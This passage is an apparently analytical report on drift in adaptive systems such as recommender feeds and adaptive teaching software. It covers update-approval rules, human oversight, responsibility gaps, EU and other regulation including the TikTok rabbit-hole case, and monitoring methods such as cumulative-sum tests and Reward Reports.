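Every update passes when the approver compares it with the previous version, yet after 20 updates the program is 12.5 points worse on both measures. An approver who compared each update with the original program would reject the second one, because it is no better than the original on either measure.

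Feng and colleagues simulated 200 rounds with steps of this size and a regulator that had to judge each update from limited data. When the regulator compared updates with the latest approved version, it approved about nine, and specificity fell from 78.7 to 71.9 per cent and sensitivity from 78.8 to 71.5 per cent. When it compared them with the original version, it approved only about one, and both measures ended near 78 per cent.

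However, comparing updates with a fixed original protects only the original standard. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternately worsened and improved. The original scored about 70 per cent on both measures, so a much better version could get a lot worse and still pass. The regulator who compared updates with the original ended with a version that scored 75 per cent, while the one who compared them with the latest version ended with one that scored 80 per cent.

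The safer rule is to compare each update with every version approved so far. Under this rule, the program ended at about 78 per cent in the first simulation and 80 per cent in the second. The rule also makes each test stricter, because a regulator who runs hundreds of tests will otherwise approve some bad updates by chance.

All these comparisons depend on a good measure of performance. A hospital can often find out later who was ill, and a school can set a paper test, but a feed's operator usually has only proxies, such as viewing time. If each update slightly increases viewing time, each new version will pass a comparison with every earlier one on that measure, even if users are worse off.

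### Approving the way the system learns

An approver could instead approve the procedure by which the system changes. Feng and colleagues describe an FDA proposal from 2019 under which a manufacturer would state in advance what changes it planned and how it would check them. Once the FDA had agreed, the manufacturer could release updates without asking again. (The next section covers the law on such changes.)

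Comparing each update with all approved versions could form part of such a procedure. Feng and colleagues prove that their version of this rule keeps the expected number of bad approvals within a chosen period below a chosen limit. The rule slows improvement somewhat. When every proposed version was a large improvement, sensitivity and specificity averaged 75.3 per cent over the run, compared with 77.0 per cent under the laxer rule of checking only against the latest version.

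The proof assumes that the patients and the source of the data stay the same. To test what happens when they change, the researchers simulated updates that were worse than the current version on average but better at certain times, which is when the rule sometimes approved them. Sensitivity and specificity averaged 68.7 per cent over the run, compared with about 71 per cent for a regulator who approved no updates. The gap was 14 points in the final round, but that figure depends on where in the cycle the simulation stopped. A follow-up, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), looks for rules that still control errors when the data shift.

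An approved procedure is reliable only in the conditions for which someone has validated it, so the approval no longer holds once those conditions change. The conditions are especially hard to maintain for a feed, because its recommendations can change the population that supplies its data.

Still, evidence about a good update procedure should stay valid longer than evidence about a single version. A vendor that checks every refit against pupils' scores on paper tests deserves more trust than one that checks only its own predictions. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts fully review the system every couple of years, with an automatic rule handling updates in between. The approval would then expire on a known date, although conditions could still change before the next review.

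### Limits that no update may cross

An approver who cannot predict a system's behaviour may still be able to set limits on it. A rule such as "Never recommend self-harm content to a child" applies to every version of a feed, however often the operator retrains it.

*Delegation Without Living Governance* (2026) argues that rules written in advance cannot govern systems that make judgments faster than people can review them, and that such systems fail more through gradual drift than through single bad decisions. The paper offers no data, and its claim about rules is too strong. Software can check a limit as quickly as the system makes choices. If an AI agent may spend at most £100, the payment system can enforce that limit however old the agent's policy is.

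Limits also cover only the problems their designers anticipated, and training can lead a system to replace a forbidden behaviour with another bad one, as happened with the booking assistant described earlier. Many content limits depend on software to recognise the content. If teenagers invent new slang for self-harm, the software will miss it, and the limit will weaken even though its wording is the same.

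A feed also needs limits on its mix. The operator of the dieting feed could have capped dieting content at 15 per cent of any user's feed, which would have stopped most of the drift, but someone would have had to choose that category and number in advance. Limits are therefore most useful against harms that people can name and measure, and they cannot show that a maths program still teaches well.

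### A person in the loop

Many organisations rely on a person who reviews the system's decisions and can overrule them. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, doubts that this is enough. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) sets out four conditions for effective review. The reviewer needs a way to intervene, the information to judge a decision, the freedom to overrule it, and the intention to protect the people it affects.

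Reviewers often lack at least one of these. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups. Advisers were formally allowed to change the result, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some managers discouraged or prohibited changes. In a study with 27 radiologists, accuracy fell significantly when the AI suggested a wrong reading of a mammogram, even among experienced radiologists. In field experiments, 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending were no more likely to follow fair recommendations than unfair ones.

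The EDPS also cites an audit of Viogén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in which police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. The system may usually have been right, so that figure alone does not show that the officers were careless. Comparing agreement before and after an update would reveal more. Suppose an update changes the recommendation in 20 of 100 cases. A reviewer whose judgments stay the same can agree with the old or the new recommendation in each of those 20, but not both, so the two agreement rates across all 100 cases cannot average more than 90 per cent. If officers agreed with both versions 95 per cent of the time on the same cases, some of their judgments must have changed when the recommendations did.

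Even an attentive reviewer may miss drift when checking one decision at a time. Each clip in the dieting feed may be harmless, and one more fractions exercise will seem reasonable for nearly any pupil. When a system makes very many decisions, reviewers can check only a sample, usually after the decisions have taken effect. The EDPS warns that errors outside the sample may go unnoticed, and recommends samples that cover different groups of people and include more of the risky cases.

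Reviewers also become less watchful when errors are rare. Airport security staff have the same problem, so some X-ray systems insert images of fake threats to keep them alert. An operator could similarly add deliberately bad decisions to a reviewer's queue, before any of them took effect.

Experiments at Harvard show that better design can help people make better decisions with AI. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose the better of two exercise plans for fictional clients, such as a 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible. A simulated AI adviser was wrong in 6 of 21 cases. A second program chose whether to show a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, advice on request, or nothing. Its choice depended on the person's earlier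 answers, how much they enjoyed thinking hard, the topic of the question, and whether the adviser was right.

The first experiment had 316 participants. The table compares this adaptive support, trained to improve immediate accuracy, with the usual practice of always showing a recommendation and an explanation.

| Participants | Adaptive support | Recommendation every time | AI adviser alone |
|---|---|---|---|
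| Enjoy thinking hard more | 75% correct | 67% | 71% |
| Enjoy thinking hard less | 70% correct | 65% | 71% |

In a second experiment with 964 people, adaptive support again did better than always showing recommendations, always showing explanations or varying the help at random. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, announced the work's journal publication in 2026. According to the announcement, Buçinca thinks that rules such as the EU's AI Act assume a human reviewer will reduce errors, but that a poorly designed interaction can undermine the review. This view mostly fits the EDPS's position.

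The gains came largely from withholding wrong advice, and the researchers had told the program when the advice was wrong. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A real system would have to estimate its own uncertainty, and that estimate could become less reliable as conditions changed.

The researchers had also fixed the support program's policy before the experiments began, after training it on data from 142 earlier participants. The program therefore adapted to each person's history without retraining. Its policy covered only 64 possible situations, few enough for someone to read it in full. A later manuscript, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), lists being able to inspect the policy before deployment as one advantage of the method. The experiments are good evidence for adaptive support under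 a fixed policy, but not for approving a system that keeps retraining.

In the training data, participants who got less enjoyment from thinking hard opened optional advice 21 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the others. Reviewers may likewise not look at information that is available to them. The same group did worse on a later test without AI after support designed for accuracy than after support designed for learning (56 against 66 per cent correct). The larger experiment did not confirm that difference, so it is only weak evidence that the help that works best now could leave a reviewer less able to work alone later.

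### Who answers for a change nobody foresaw

When an approval has expired unnoticed and someone is harmed, it may be unclear who is to blame. In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a great deal of money.

Matthias argues that we can fairly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to act differently. The operator of an ordinary machine is responsible when it works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer is responsible when it does not. But a lift that learns by trial and error changes its own parameters after leaving the factory, so neither party could have predicted that it would keep a passenger waiting a long time. The long wait need not even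 be a defect, because errors are part of how the lift learns. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is justly responsible for what the machines do.

One reply is that deploying the machine was itself a choice. *responsibility gaps-A*, a short text on AI ethics, describes a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon knowing that it could commit a war crime. The commander does not control what the weapon does but is still at least partly responsible. Similarly, a vendor may be unable to foresee that a refit will hold back a particular pupil, but it can foresee that refits sometimes go wrong, so it cannot excuse itself merely by saying that it could not predict that particular failure.

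Matthias concedes part of this in a footnote, saying that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. He treats this as a separate issue, but for drift it is close to the main one. His examples are mostly sudden events, such as a Mars rover falling into a hole or a robot pet running into a child. When a feed drifts over twelve weeks, its operator has that long to notice the change and does not need to predict it.

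Matthias also argues that people often cannot supervise a learning machine, because it acts too fast or has more information than they do. He adds that nobody would need a diagnostic machine if an expert could check every diagnosis. This is a good objection to reviewing every decision, but not to checking the overall pattern. A building manager cannot approve each lift journey but can easily check average waiting times for each floor. Matthias replies that statistics cannot guarantee that a machine will make no errors, which is true, but a duty to monitor the machine does not require that guarantee.

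Some of the gap remains, because an operator may monitor a system carefully and still miss a harm that no reasonable check would have caught. Matthias notes that society already uses taxes and insurance to share the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault, and it could do the same for these harms.

In other cases, the blame may fall on the wrong person. The EDPS warns against making reviewers scapegoats for failures in the system around them. In a classroom, parents will probably complain first to the teacher, who may not know that the program had been refitted. By Matthias's own standard, responsibility should follow control. The vendor should answer for changing the program without checking the results, and the school for continuing to use it without asking what had changed.

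## What the law counts as a change

European law will give some support to a school that asks its vendor what has changed, but not before December 2027. The European Union regulates adaptive systems under two laws. The AI Act treats an AI system as a product and requires an assessment before it goes on sale and again after a large enough modification. The Digital Services Act (DSA) treats a feed as a service and requires the operator of a very large one to reassess its risks every year, even if the operator has modified nothing. An adaptive maths program comes mainly under the AI Act, and a very large social media feed mainly under the DSA.

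### Products that change after assessment

The AI Act's definition of an AI system allows for drift. SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024), a copy of the official text, defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as recommendations, and that "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptiveness optional, so a system can qualify whether or not it keeps learning after deployment.

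The Act's heavier duties apply only to high-risk systems. It lists four high-risk uses in education: deciding on admissions, evaluating learning outcomes, assessing what level of education a person should receive, and detecting cheating in tests. The entry on learning outcomes expressly covers results used to steer a pupil's learning. A learner model does this when it picks the next exercise. A vendor can declare a listed system low-risk if, for example, it only does preparatory work for a human assessment. But systems that profile people cannot use this exemption, and a running estimate of what each pupil knows looks very much like a profile. The list does not include social media feeds.

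The vendor of a high-risk education program has to check it against requirements on accuracy, data, documentation and human oversight before selling it. No outside inspector takes part. If someone later makes a "substantial modification", the program counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. The Act defines a substantial modification as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the initial assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the program's intended purpose.

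The law's reference point is therefore what the vendor foresaw, whereas decision drift is measured against what the system did before. Suppose the vendor's documents state that pupils may need between two and five correct answers to move on. A refit that raises the number from two to four would double the work for some pupils but stay within the range the vendor assessed.

Under *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, changes to the algorithm and performance of a system that keeps learning do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, adds that such changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. It also notes that providers can choose how much the first assessment covers.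 A provider that describes a wide range of future behaviour will seldom need a new assessment, although it should have to show that the whole range is acceptable.

The table applies these rules to the maths program. The answers are tentative because the Commission's AI Office was still drafting its guidelines in June.

| What happens | Does it call for a new assessment? |
|---|---|
| The vendor refits the model as planned, within the stated limits | No |
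| A refit makes the program much less accurate for one group of pupils | Probably, if it goes beyond those limits |
| A school lowers the mastery threshold in the vendor's settings menu | Unclear |
| The vendor adds a chatbot tutor | Probably, unless the first assessment covered it |
| Pupils start looking answers up | No, because nobody has changed the program |

Changing options in the settings menu resembles one of CERRE's examples, in which an employer adjusts the scoring weights of a recruitment program and lowers the cut-off for its shortlist. The risks may change even though the code and training data stay the same. Anyone who makes a substantial modification also takes on the provider's legal duties, so a school that reconfigured a program too heavily could, in principle, take on the vendor's responsibilities for it.

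Another of the paper's examples involves four hospital systems from different vendors. One rates patients' risk before surgery, and the others use its ratings, for instance to decide when to sound an alarm on the ward. The rating system's vendor recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which improves its accuracy for elderly patients. A given rating now corresponds to a different mix of patients, so the ward alarms may become less reliable even though nobody has changed them and no single system has undergone a substantial modification.

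Article 15 also bears directly on drift. It requires developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn to reduce, as far as possible, the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A program that stops testing pupils it has passed, then refits itself on those who remain, could fall under this rule. A vendor that refits its program by hand once a year might argue that the program does not "continue to learn", since the recital describes learning as automatic adaptation.

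Article 72 requires post-market monitoring, which means the provider must collect and analyse data on a high-risk system's performance throughout its life and check that it still meets the Act's requirements. This duty applies even if nobody modifies the system, so it is the Act's best protection against changes that come from pupils or the outside world.

### What applies in December 2026

None of these high-risk duties applies to maths vendors yet. The dates below come from the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

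| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions and the first prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules |
| 2 December 2026 | New prohibitions on AI-generated child abuse material and intimate images without consent |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for the listed high-risk uses |
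| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

The duties for listed uses, including those in education, were due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the National Law Review. In July, an amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them by sixteen months. It attributes the delay to the late arrival of technical standards and national supervisory bodies. By October, according to the European Parliament, the standards organisations had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

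The prohibitions already apply to schools and feeds. Schools may not use AI to infer pupils' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, and nobody may supply a system that exploits a person's age to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. These rules cover a system's behaviour at any time, so nobody has to show that it has changed.

The Act also applies a different test to older products. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties start is generally exempt from them until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A vendor that wants to avoid the duties therefore has a reason to keep an old design and change only its parameters.

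### The American plan for changes

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also lets manufacturers get future changes approved in advance. Congress gave this approach a legal basis in 2022, three years after the proposal that Feng and colleagues described, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices in December 2024.

In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the specific modifications it intends to make, sets out how it will develop, test and release them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again. A change outside the plan may need a new application.

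This resembles the AI Act's exemption, but the FDA reviews the plan before the device goes on sale. The vendor of a European maths program would set its own limits and judge whether it had kept to them, at least until a supervisory authority checked. The FDA also asks for changes specific enough to verify, which would rule out a promise merely to "improve with use".

Congress added a safeguard against bio-creep. Many devices reach the American market because they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device. A manufacturer making that comparison may use only the version of the earlier device that the FDA originally cleared or approved, before any changes under the plan. The rule covers only comparisons between products, so whether a device gets worse under its own plan depends on the tests in that plan.

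### Services that need reassessing every year

The DSA places its strictest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They apply now.

| Duty | What a very large platform must do |
|---|---|
| Recommender transparency | Explain the main factors behind recommendations and why some count for more, and offer at least one option that does not use profiling |
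| Risk assessment | Assess systemic risks at least once a year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on them |
| Mitigation | Take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures, which may include testing and adapting the recommender |
| Audit | Pay for an independent audit at least once a year |
| Researcher access | Give researchers access to public data and, after a vetting procedure, to internal data on systemic risks |

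The transparency duty reveals little about drift. A platform that tells users viewing time counts for more than likes can change both weights every week, and the statement will stay true as long as viewing time still counts for more. The risk assessment is more useful because it covers the service's effects on matters such as mental well-being and the protection of minors. The platform would have to assess the risk whether it came from an edit, a retrained model or a user's growing history.

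Outsiders need data to check such an assessment, and platforms have been slow to provide it. In October 2025 the Commission made a preliminary finding against TikTok over researchers' access to public data, and in December it fined X €120 million, partly for restricting such access.

July's amendment to the AI Act also makes the DSA's risk assessments, mitigation measures and audits the "first point of entry" for examining an AI system that forms part of a large platform. The Commission can still enforce the AI Act afterwards.

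### The case against TikTok's feed

The Commission opened proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024, which IT-Online reports covered addictive design and the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender. The Commission issued a preliminary finding on addictive design in February 2026. On 6 November 2026, in press release IP/26/2361, it announced its preliminary view that the recommender itself broke the DSA. *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, a short version of the release, describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. It says that an endless supply of videos about sadness, isolation or body image can harm people's mental health.

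According to the full release, which Bot Mutiny's *TikTok For You Feed Breaches DSA, EU Finds* (2026) quotes at length, TikTok did not adequately assess how its recommender could lead people into rabbit holes and did not do enough to prevent this. Its measures for diversifying the feed leave too much similar content. The "not interested" button may not change the feed enough, because the algorithm gives viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something. This is the same conflict as with the user who asks for less football and then lingers on a football clip.

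Officials told journalists that psychologists, psychiatrists and system-design specialists helped the investigators examine roughly 20,000 videos, as Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*. The investigators chose videos that were legal and within TikTok's rules, such as those following the "what I eat in a day" trend. The officials argued that one such video may be harmless but hundreds in a row are not. They said that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the "not interested" button stops working after a while.

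The officials also said they did not need the exact algorithm because they had TikTok's internal documents and data. They are keeping their test methods secret so platforms cannot prepare for them. This is sensible, but it leaves the public unable to judge the evidence. The 20,000 videos could have come from a few accounts over several weeks or from thousands of accounts over a few minutes, and only the longer tests could show how a feed drifts.

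Independent research supports part of the allegation. The TikTok audit by Pecher and colleagues found that feeds narrowed much more for some topics than for others, but it did not test body image or sadness.

The finding on risk assessment is easier to check, because TikTok publishes its reports. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examines the 2025 report, in which TikTok acknowledges that recommendations can narrow a feed and that repeated viewing of permitted content may harm well-being. But TikTok rates these risks only as part of a broader category, "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes extended use and dangerous challenges. It rates the category "Medium-High" before its safeguards and "Medium" after them.

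TikTok's main safeguard, called dispersion, breaks up runs of similar videos on sensitive themes. The report does not state how much repetition the software allows. TikTok supports the lower rating with the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. Isola objects that dispersion applies to videos that don't break the rules, so the number of removals cannot show whether it works. That objection seems decisive, and TikTok would need to report how often users still receive a fifth or tenth video on the same theme.

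A safeguard may also not reach every user. Martin recounts an internal TikTok review, first reported by Bloomberg, which found that the company had excluded about 10 per cent of users, as a control group, from changes meant to limit repeated exposure. The group included an American 16-year-old who took his own life in 2022 after seeing a stream of videos about sadness and suicide. The review does not establish that the feed caused his death. Because a company can withhold safeguards from some users in this way, a risk report should state how many users have each one.

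This finding came more than two and a half years after the proceedings began. If TikTok's model changes as often as Monolith, the versions that investigators tested early on had been replaced long before then. But the finding concerns a design that treats watching and liking as signs of interest and recommends similar videos in response. Retraining leaves that design in place, so the finding does not depend on any one version.

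The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on what users explicitly ask for, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Dropping viewing time would help people who cannot look away from something they would rather not see. It would do less for a teenager who likes and saves every dieting video, because those likes would still lead TikTok to recommend more of them. Regular testing matters more for that teenager, if the tests follow an account for weeks.

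TikTok rejects the findings. In a statement quoted in *EU says 'rabbit hole' video feeds on TikTok violate its digital rules* (Chan, 2026), the company calls them "fundamentally inaccurate" and says they misrepresent the platform's architecture, but it names no specific error. It had called the February findings "categorically false", according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). TikTok can now inspect the Commission's file and reply in writing. The findings were still preliminary in early December, but a final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

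### The proposed KIDS Act

In September 2026 the Commission proposed another law, the KIDS Act. According to Martin, it would bar platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, and officials say the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on it.

The word "solely" might let a platform comply while viewing time still decides most of the ranking. The platform could ask children to pick three interests when they join, then give those answers a small weight in its formula. To prevent this, the final text would have to limit how much engagement may count or require platforms to show that stated preferences change the feed.

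### China's register of algorithms

China combines elements of both European approaches. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, require operators of services that can influence public opinion to file details with the internet regulator. These include the type of algorithm, where the operator uses it and a self-assessment report. Operators have ten working days to update the details if they change. An operator would have to report a new type of algorithm, but probably not a new set of parameters.

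The rules also require operators to review their models, data and results regularly, and to let users switch off personalised recommendations. They forbid models designed to get users addicted, and encourage operators to break up runs of similar content, much as TikTok's dispersion does. Operators must also promote "mainstream" values, so the regulator influences what a feed shows more of as well as how far it may narrow.

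### A feed whose code never changes

The frozen dieting feed, which narrows over twelve weeks only because one user's history grows, is a hard test for all these rules.

Under the AI Act, the feed is not a high-risk system, so the operator has no assessment to repeat. Even if it were, a substantial modification requires a change to the system, and the operator could truthfully say it had made none. A lawyer for the user might reply that a growing history is a form of learning, because the feed automatically adapts what it shows. But the operator could then claim the exemption for changes determined in advance, since a personalised feed's response to clicks is its most foreseeable feature. The remaining provision, post-market monitoring, would apply only if the feed were high-risk.

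The DSA handles the case much better because its duty to assess risk applies whether or not anything has changed. A very large platform must assess the risks arising from the design and functioning of its recommender, and a design that lets a few clicks determine a third of the feed is such a risk from the first day. The allegation against TikTok concerns exactly this kind of risk. Smaller platforms, however, have no duty to carry out the yearly assessment. On a very large platform, the twelve-week drift could happen four times between two assessments, and a rating for a whole category of risk may hide the few users whose feeds have narrowed most. In China, the drift would not alter the details the operator has filed, so detecting it would depend on the operator's own regular reviews.

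The AI Act covers the maths program, but the DSA does not, because the program is not a platform on which users share content with the public. If the program stays the same while pupils start looking answers up, more of those it passes will lack the skill. The AI Act requires no new assessment in this case, because nobody has modified the program. From December 2027 the vendor's monitoring ought to reveal the problem, but only if the vendor compares the program's estimates with tests that pupils take without their phones.

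## What to monitor, and how

A vendor or platform that has to monitor an adaptive system must first decide what to measure, and official guidance does not yet settle this. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It lists problems but sets no standard, and it sorts monitoring into six kinds: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service runs reliably, how people and the system interact, security, compliance, and large-scale effects on people. Workshop participants complained that they often did not know what to monitor or which methods to trust.

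The survey is mainly about generative AI, and its first category fits feeds poorly because a feed that narrows to hold someone's attention may be working as its operator intended. The following list is more useful for feeds and teaching programs.

| What to watch | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Choices on a reference set | Changes of policy, from retraining or edits | Drift from growing histories, and cases outside the set |
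| The path of individual feeds or lessons | Narrowing, whatever the cause | Which cause was at work |
| The objective and its edits | Deliberate changes | Preferences the model has learned by itself |
| Outcomes measured apart from the proxy | Harm or poor teaching, even if nothing has changed | The cause, and anything that happens between measurements |
| Whether user controls work | Buttons with little or no lasting effect | What happens to people who never use them |
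| Differences between groups | Damage to a minority that an average hides | Groups nobody thought to define |
| A long-term comparison group | The combined effect of changes since the groups split | Effects that reach both groups |

### Choices, paths and outcomes

A reference set is a fixed collection of test cases that someone runs repeatedly through a live system to see whether its choices have changed. For the maths program, the set can include all 1,024 possible records of a pupil's first ten answers. If two correct answers are no longer enough after a refit, the next run will show it.

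For a feed, the operator has to store the candidate posts and their original dates along with the test histories. Otherwise, changes caused by new posts would look like drift. Even with this data stored, the tests become less useful over time. Monolith, for instance, deletes its data on inactive items, so the model may eventually get little information from a test history full of old videos. The operator therefore has to replace test cases gradually, running old and new ones side by side for a while.

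To detect the drift in the frozen dieting feed, the overseer has to follow individual users from week to week. A reference set cannot detect it, because its stored histories never grow. The overseer also has to look at extreme cases as well as averages, for example by counting the users who get more than 30 per cent of their feed from a single sensitive topic. In a teaching program, the equivalent measure is how many exercises each pupil does before moving on.

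Averages can also hide differences between groups. Suppose pupils do six exercises per skill on average, both before and after a refit. The average would be unchanged even if the number had risen from 6 to 9 for the tenth of pupils who are still learning English and fallen from 6 to 5.67 for everyone else.

To learn whether a change is good, the overseer needs to measure an outcome that the system does not optimise. A school can set a paper test, and a platform can ask a random sample of users, a week later, whether they are glad they saw certain posts. These measurements are slow, and they don't show why an outcome changed. If marks fall, the cause may be the program, the teaching or the test.

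An overseer can test whether a "not interested" button works by setting up paired accounts and pressing the button on only one of each pair. The overseer should compare their feeds the next day and again a month later, because the button's effect may fade after a day, as European officials say happens on TikTok.

### Detecting slow drift

Someone who compares each week only with the week before will miss a change that arrives in small steps. A cumulative-sum test, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds the small steps up. Its running total is

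$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + x_t - \mu_0 - k),$$

where $x_t$ is this week's reading, $\mu_0$ is the baseline and $k$ is a slack that the overseer is willing to ignore. The total starts at 0 and never goes below it. An alarm sounds when it reaches a chosen level.

Suppose a topic's baseline share is 0.10, the slack is 0.01 and the alarm level is 0.05. Only the part of each reading above 0.11 adds to the total.

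| Week | Share of the topic | Change from the week before | Added to the total | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.06, alarm |

A rule that flags weekly jumps above 0.03 would never fire on these readings. However, because of the slack, the test would never flag a share that rose to 0.11 and stayed there. The test also detects only increases, so detecting a fall requires a second total that tracks decreases.

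False alarms can also happen by chance. If the true share stays at 0.10 and the overseer samples only 100 posts a week, there will be one about every 14 weeks on average. Someone watching 200 such topics would get about 14 false alarms a week and would probably soon stop reading them. Sampling 1,000 posts a week makes false alarms extremely rare. Raising the alarm level to 0.10 cuts them to roughly one a year per topic, even with 100 posts. In the example, the higher level would delay the genuine alarm by only a week if the share kept rising at the same rate.

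A bigger sample does not correct for changes in the outside world. People post more about dieting every January, so the share of dieting posts may rise in all feeds at once. The overseer can compare that share with the same week of the previous year or, better, with the share among users whose system has not changed.

Acting on an alarm makes the next reading harder to interpret. Suppose the operator caps the topic at 10 per cent in week five. The share falls to that level whether or not the model still favours the topic. Users also click on fewer such posts because they see fewer, and the next retraining learns from those clicks. The operator can run the reference set with the cap switched off to see what the model would choose. The operator would have to lift the cap for some users to see how they would react, which is hard to justify if the content is harmful.

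After an alarm, the overseer restarts the total at 0. If the overseer also raised the baseline to 0.14, the drift would count as normal. If the baseline went up after every alarm, the share could keep rising.

### Long-term comparison groups

An operator can keep a small random group of users on an older or non-personalised version for a year or more. If a topic takes up 14 per cent of the live feed and 10 per cent of the comparison group's feed, events in the news are unlikely to explain the difference.

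The choice of version determines what the comparison measures. People on a frozen launch model still get a feed that responds to their own histories, so comparing them with everyone else isolates the effect of later updates. Comparing the live feed with a non-personalised one measures the effect of personalisation and later updates together. Suppose the topic's share is 14 per cent in the live feed, 12 per cent with the frozen model and 10 per cent without personalisation. Of the four-point gap between the live and non-personalised feeds, the launch model's personalisation accounts for two points and later updates for the other two.

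The assignment has to be random. The film recommender MovieLens, for example, lets users choose a non-personalised model, but those who do probably differ from other users in ways that also affect what they watch.

Even a random group is not completely separate from the live algorithm. Its members see posts by people who write for that algorithm, and they talk to friends who use the live feed. If data from both groups train the same model, the difference between the groups may shrink further. Some members will leave, and those who stay may no longer resemble the group that started. Small operators have too few users for this design. A program with 5,000 pupils that holds back 1 per cent has a group of 50, which is too small to detect anything but a large effect.

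Members of the group also go without improvements. That may be acceptable for a new layout but not for a safeguard, such as the limits on repeated content that TikTok withheld from a control group. An operator can give everyone the safeguards and hold back only the other updates, but the comparison will then not measure the safeguards' effects.

### A running record of changes

Finding the cause of drift also requires a record of what the operator did and why. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (Gilbert, Dean and colleagues, 2022) proposed a document for this purpose, the Reward Report, and recommended it to regulators, standards bodies and civil society groups. The "reward" is whatever a system tries to maximise. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) provides a full template with six sections.

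| Section | What the operator writes down |
|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, since when, and whom to contact |
| Optimisation intent | The goal, the measures it optimises, the measures it only watches, and known failures |
| Institutional interface | Who has a stake in the system, and how they can contest its choices |
| Implementation | How the operator calculates the reward, collects data and retrains |
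| Evaluation | Tests before release, and how far they apply to the live system |
| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, which events require an early update, and a log of changes |

Unlike a model card, an older format that describes a model at one point in time, a Reward Report includes a log of changes, with the date and reason for each. Gilbert, Lambert and their co-authors also want designers to record what they expect each change to do and check this at the next update. That is probably the most valuable part, because a list of changes alone would not show which ones had unexpected effects.

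They illustrate the log with an imaginary program that coordinates self-driving cars to smooth traffic at a Californian motorway exit. In April, officials notice that the program behaves differently around diesel vehicles. The operator starts counting those vehicles but does not change the program's objective. By mid-May, far fewer of them are using the exit, but nobody acts on this warning. Four weeks later, in June, nearby residents complain about diesel vehicles in their streets, and officials easily find the cause by reading the earlier log entries.

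The template has been filled in for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 and designed to improve through users' feedback. Meta had not published how often it would retrain the model or what would prompt a revision, so those entries were blank, and by January 2023 there were no updates to log. In the evaluation section, users of the largest version reacted positively to about 4 per cent of its messages and marked about 1 per cent as off-topic. People may react only to very good or very bad messages, so the chatbot could be considerably worse than its ratings suggest. For the same reason, an overseer should question a random sample of users instead of relying on volunteers.

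MovieLens has a much longer log, covering 1997 to 2015, which includes the switch to a different recommendation method in 2003 and the introduction of a choice between models in 2014. The report notes no cases of misalignment, but it also says the data are too coarse to detect the effects of the site's recommendations, partly because the site records when people rate a film and not when they watch it. The lack of reported cases is therefore weak evidence that there was no feedback loop.

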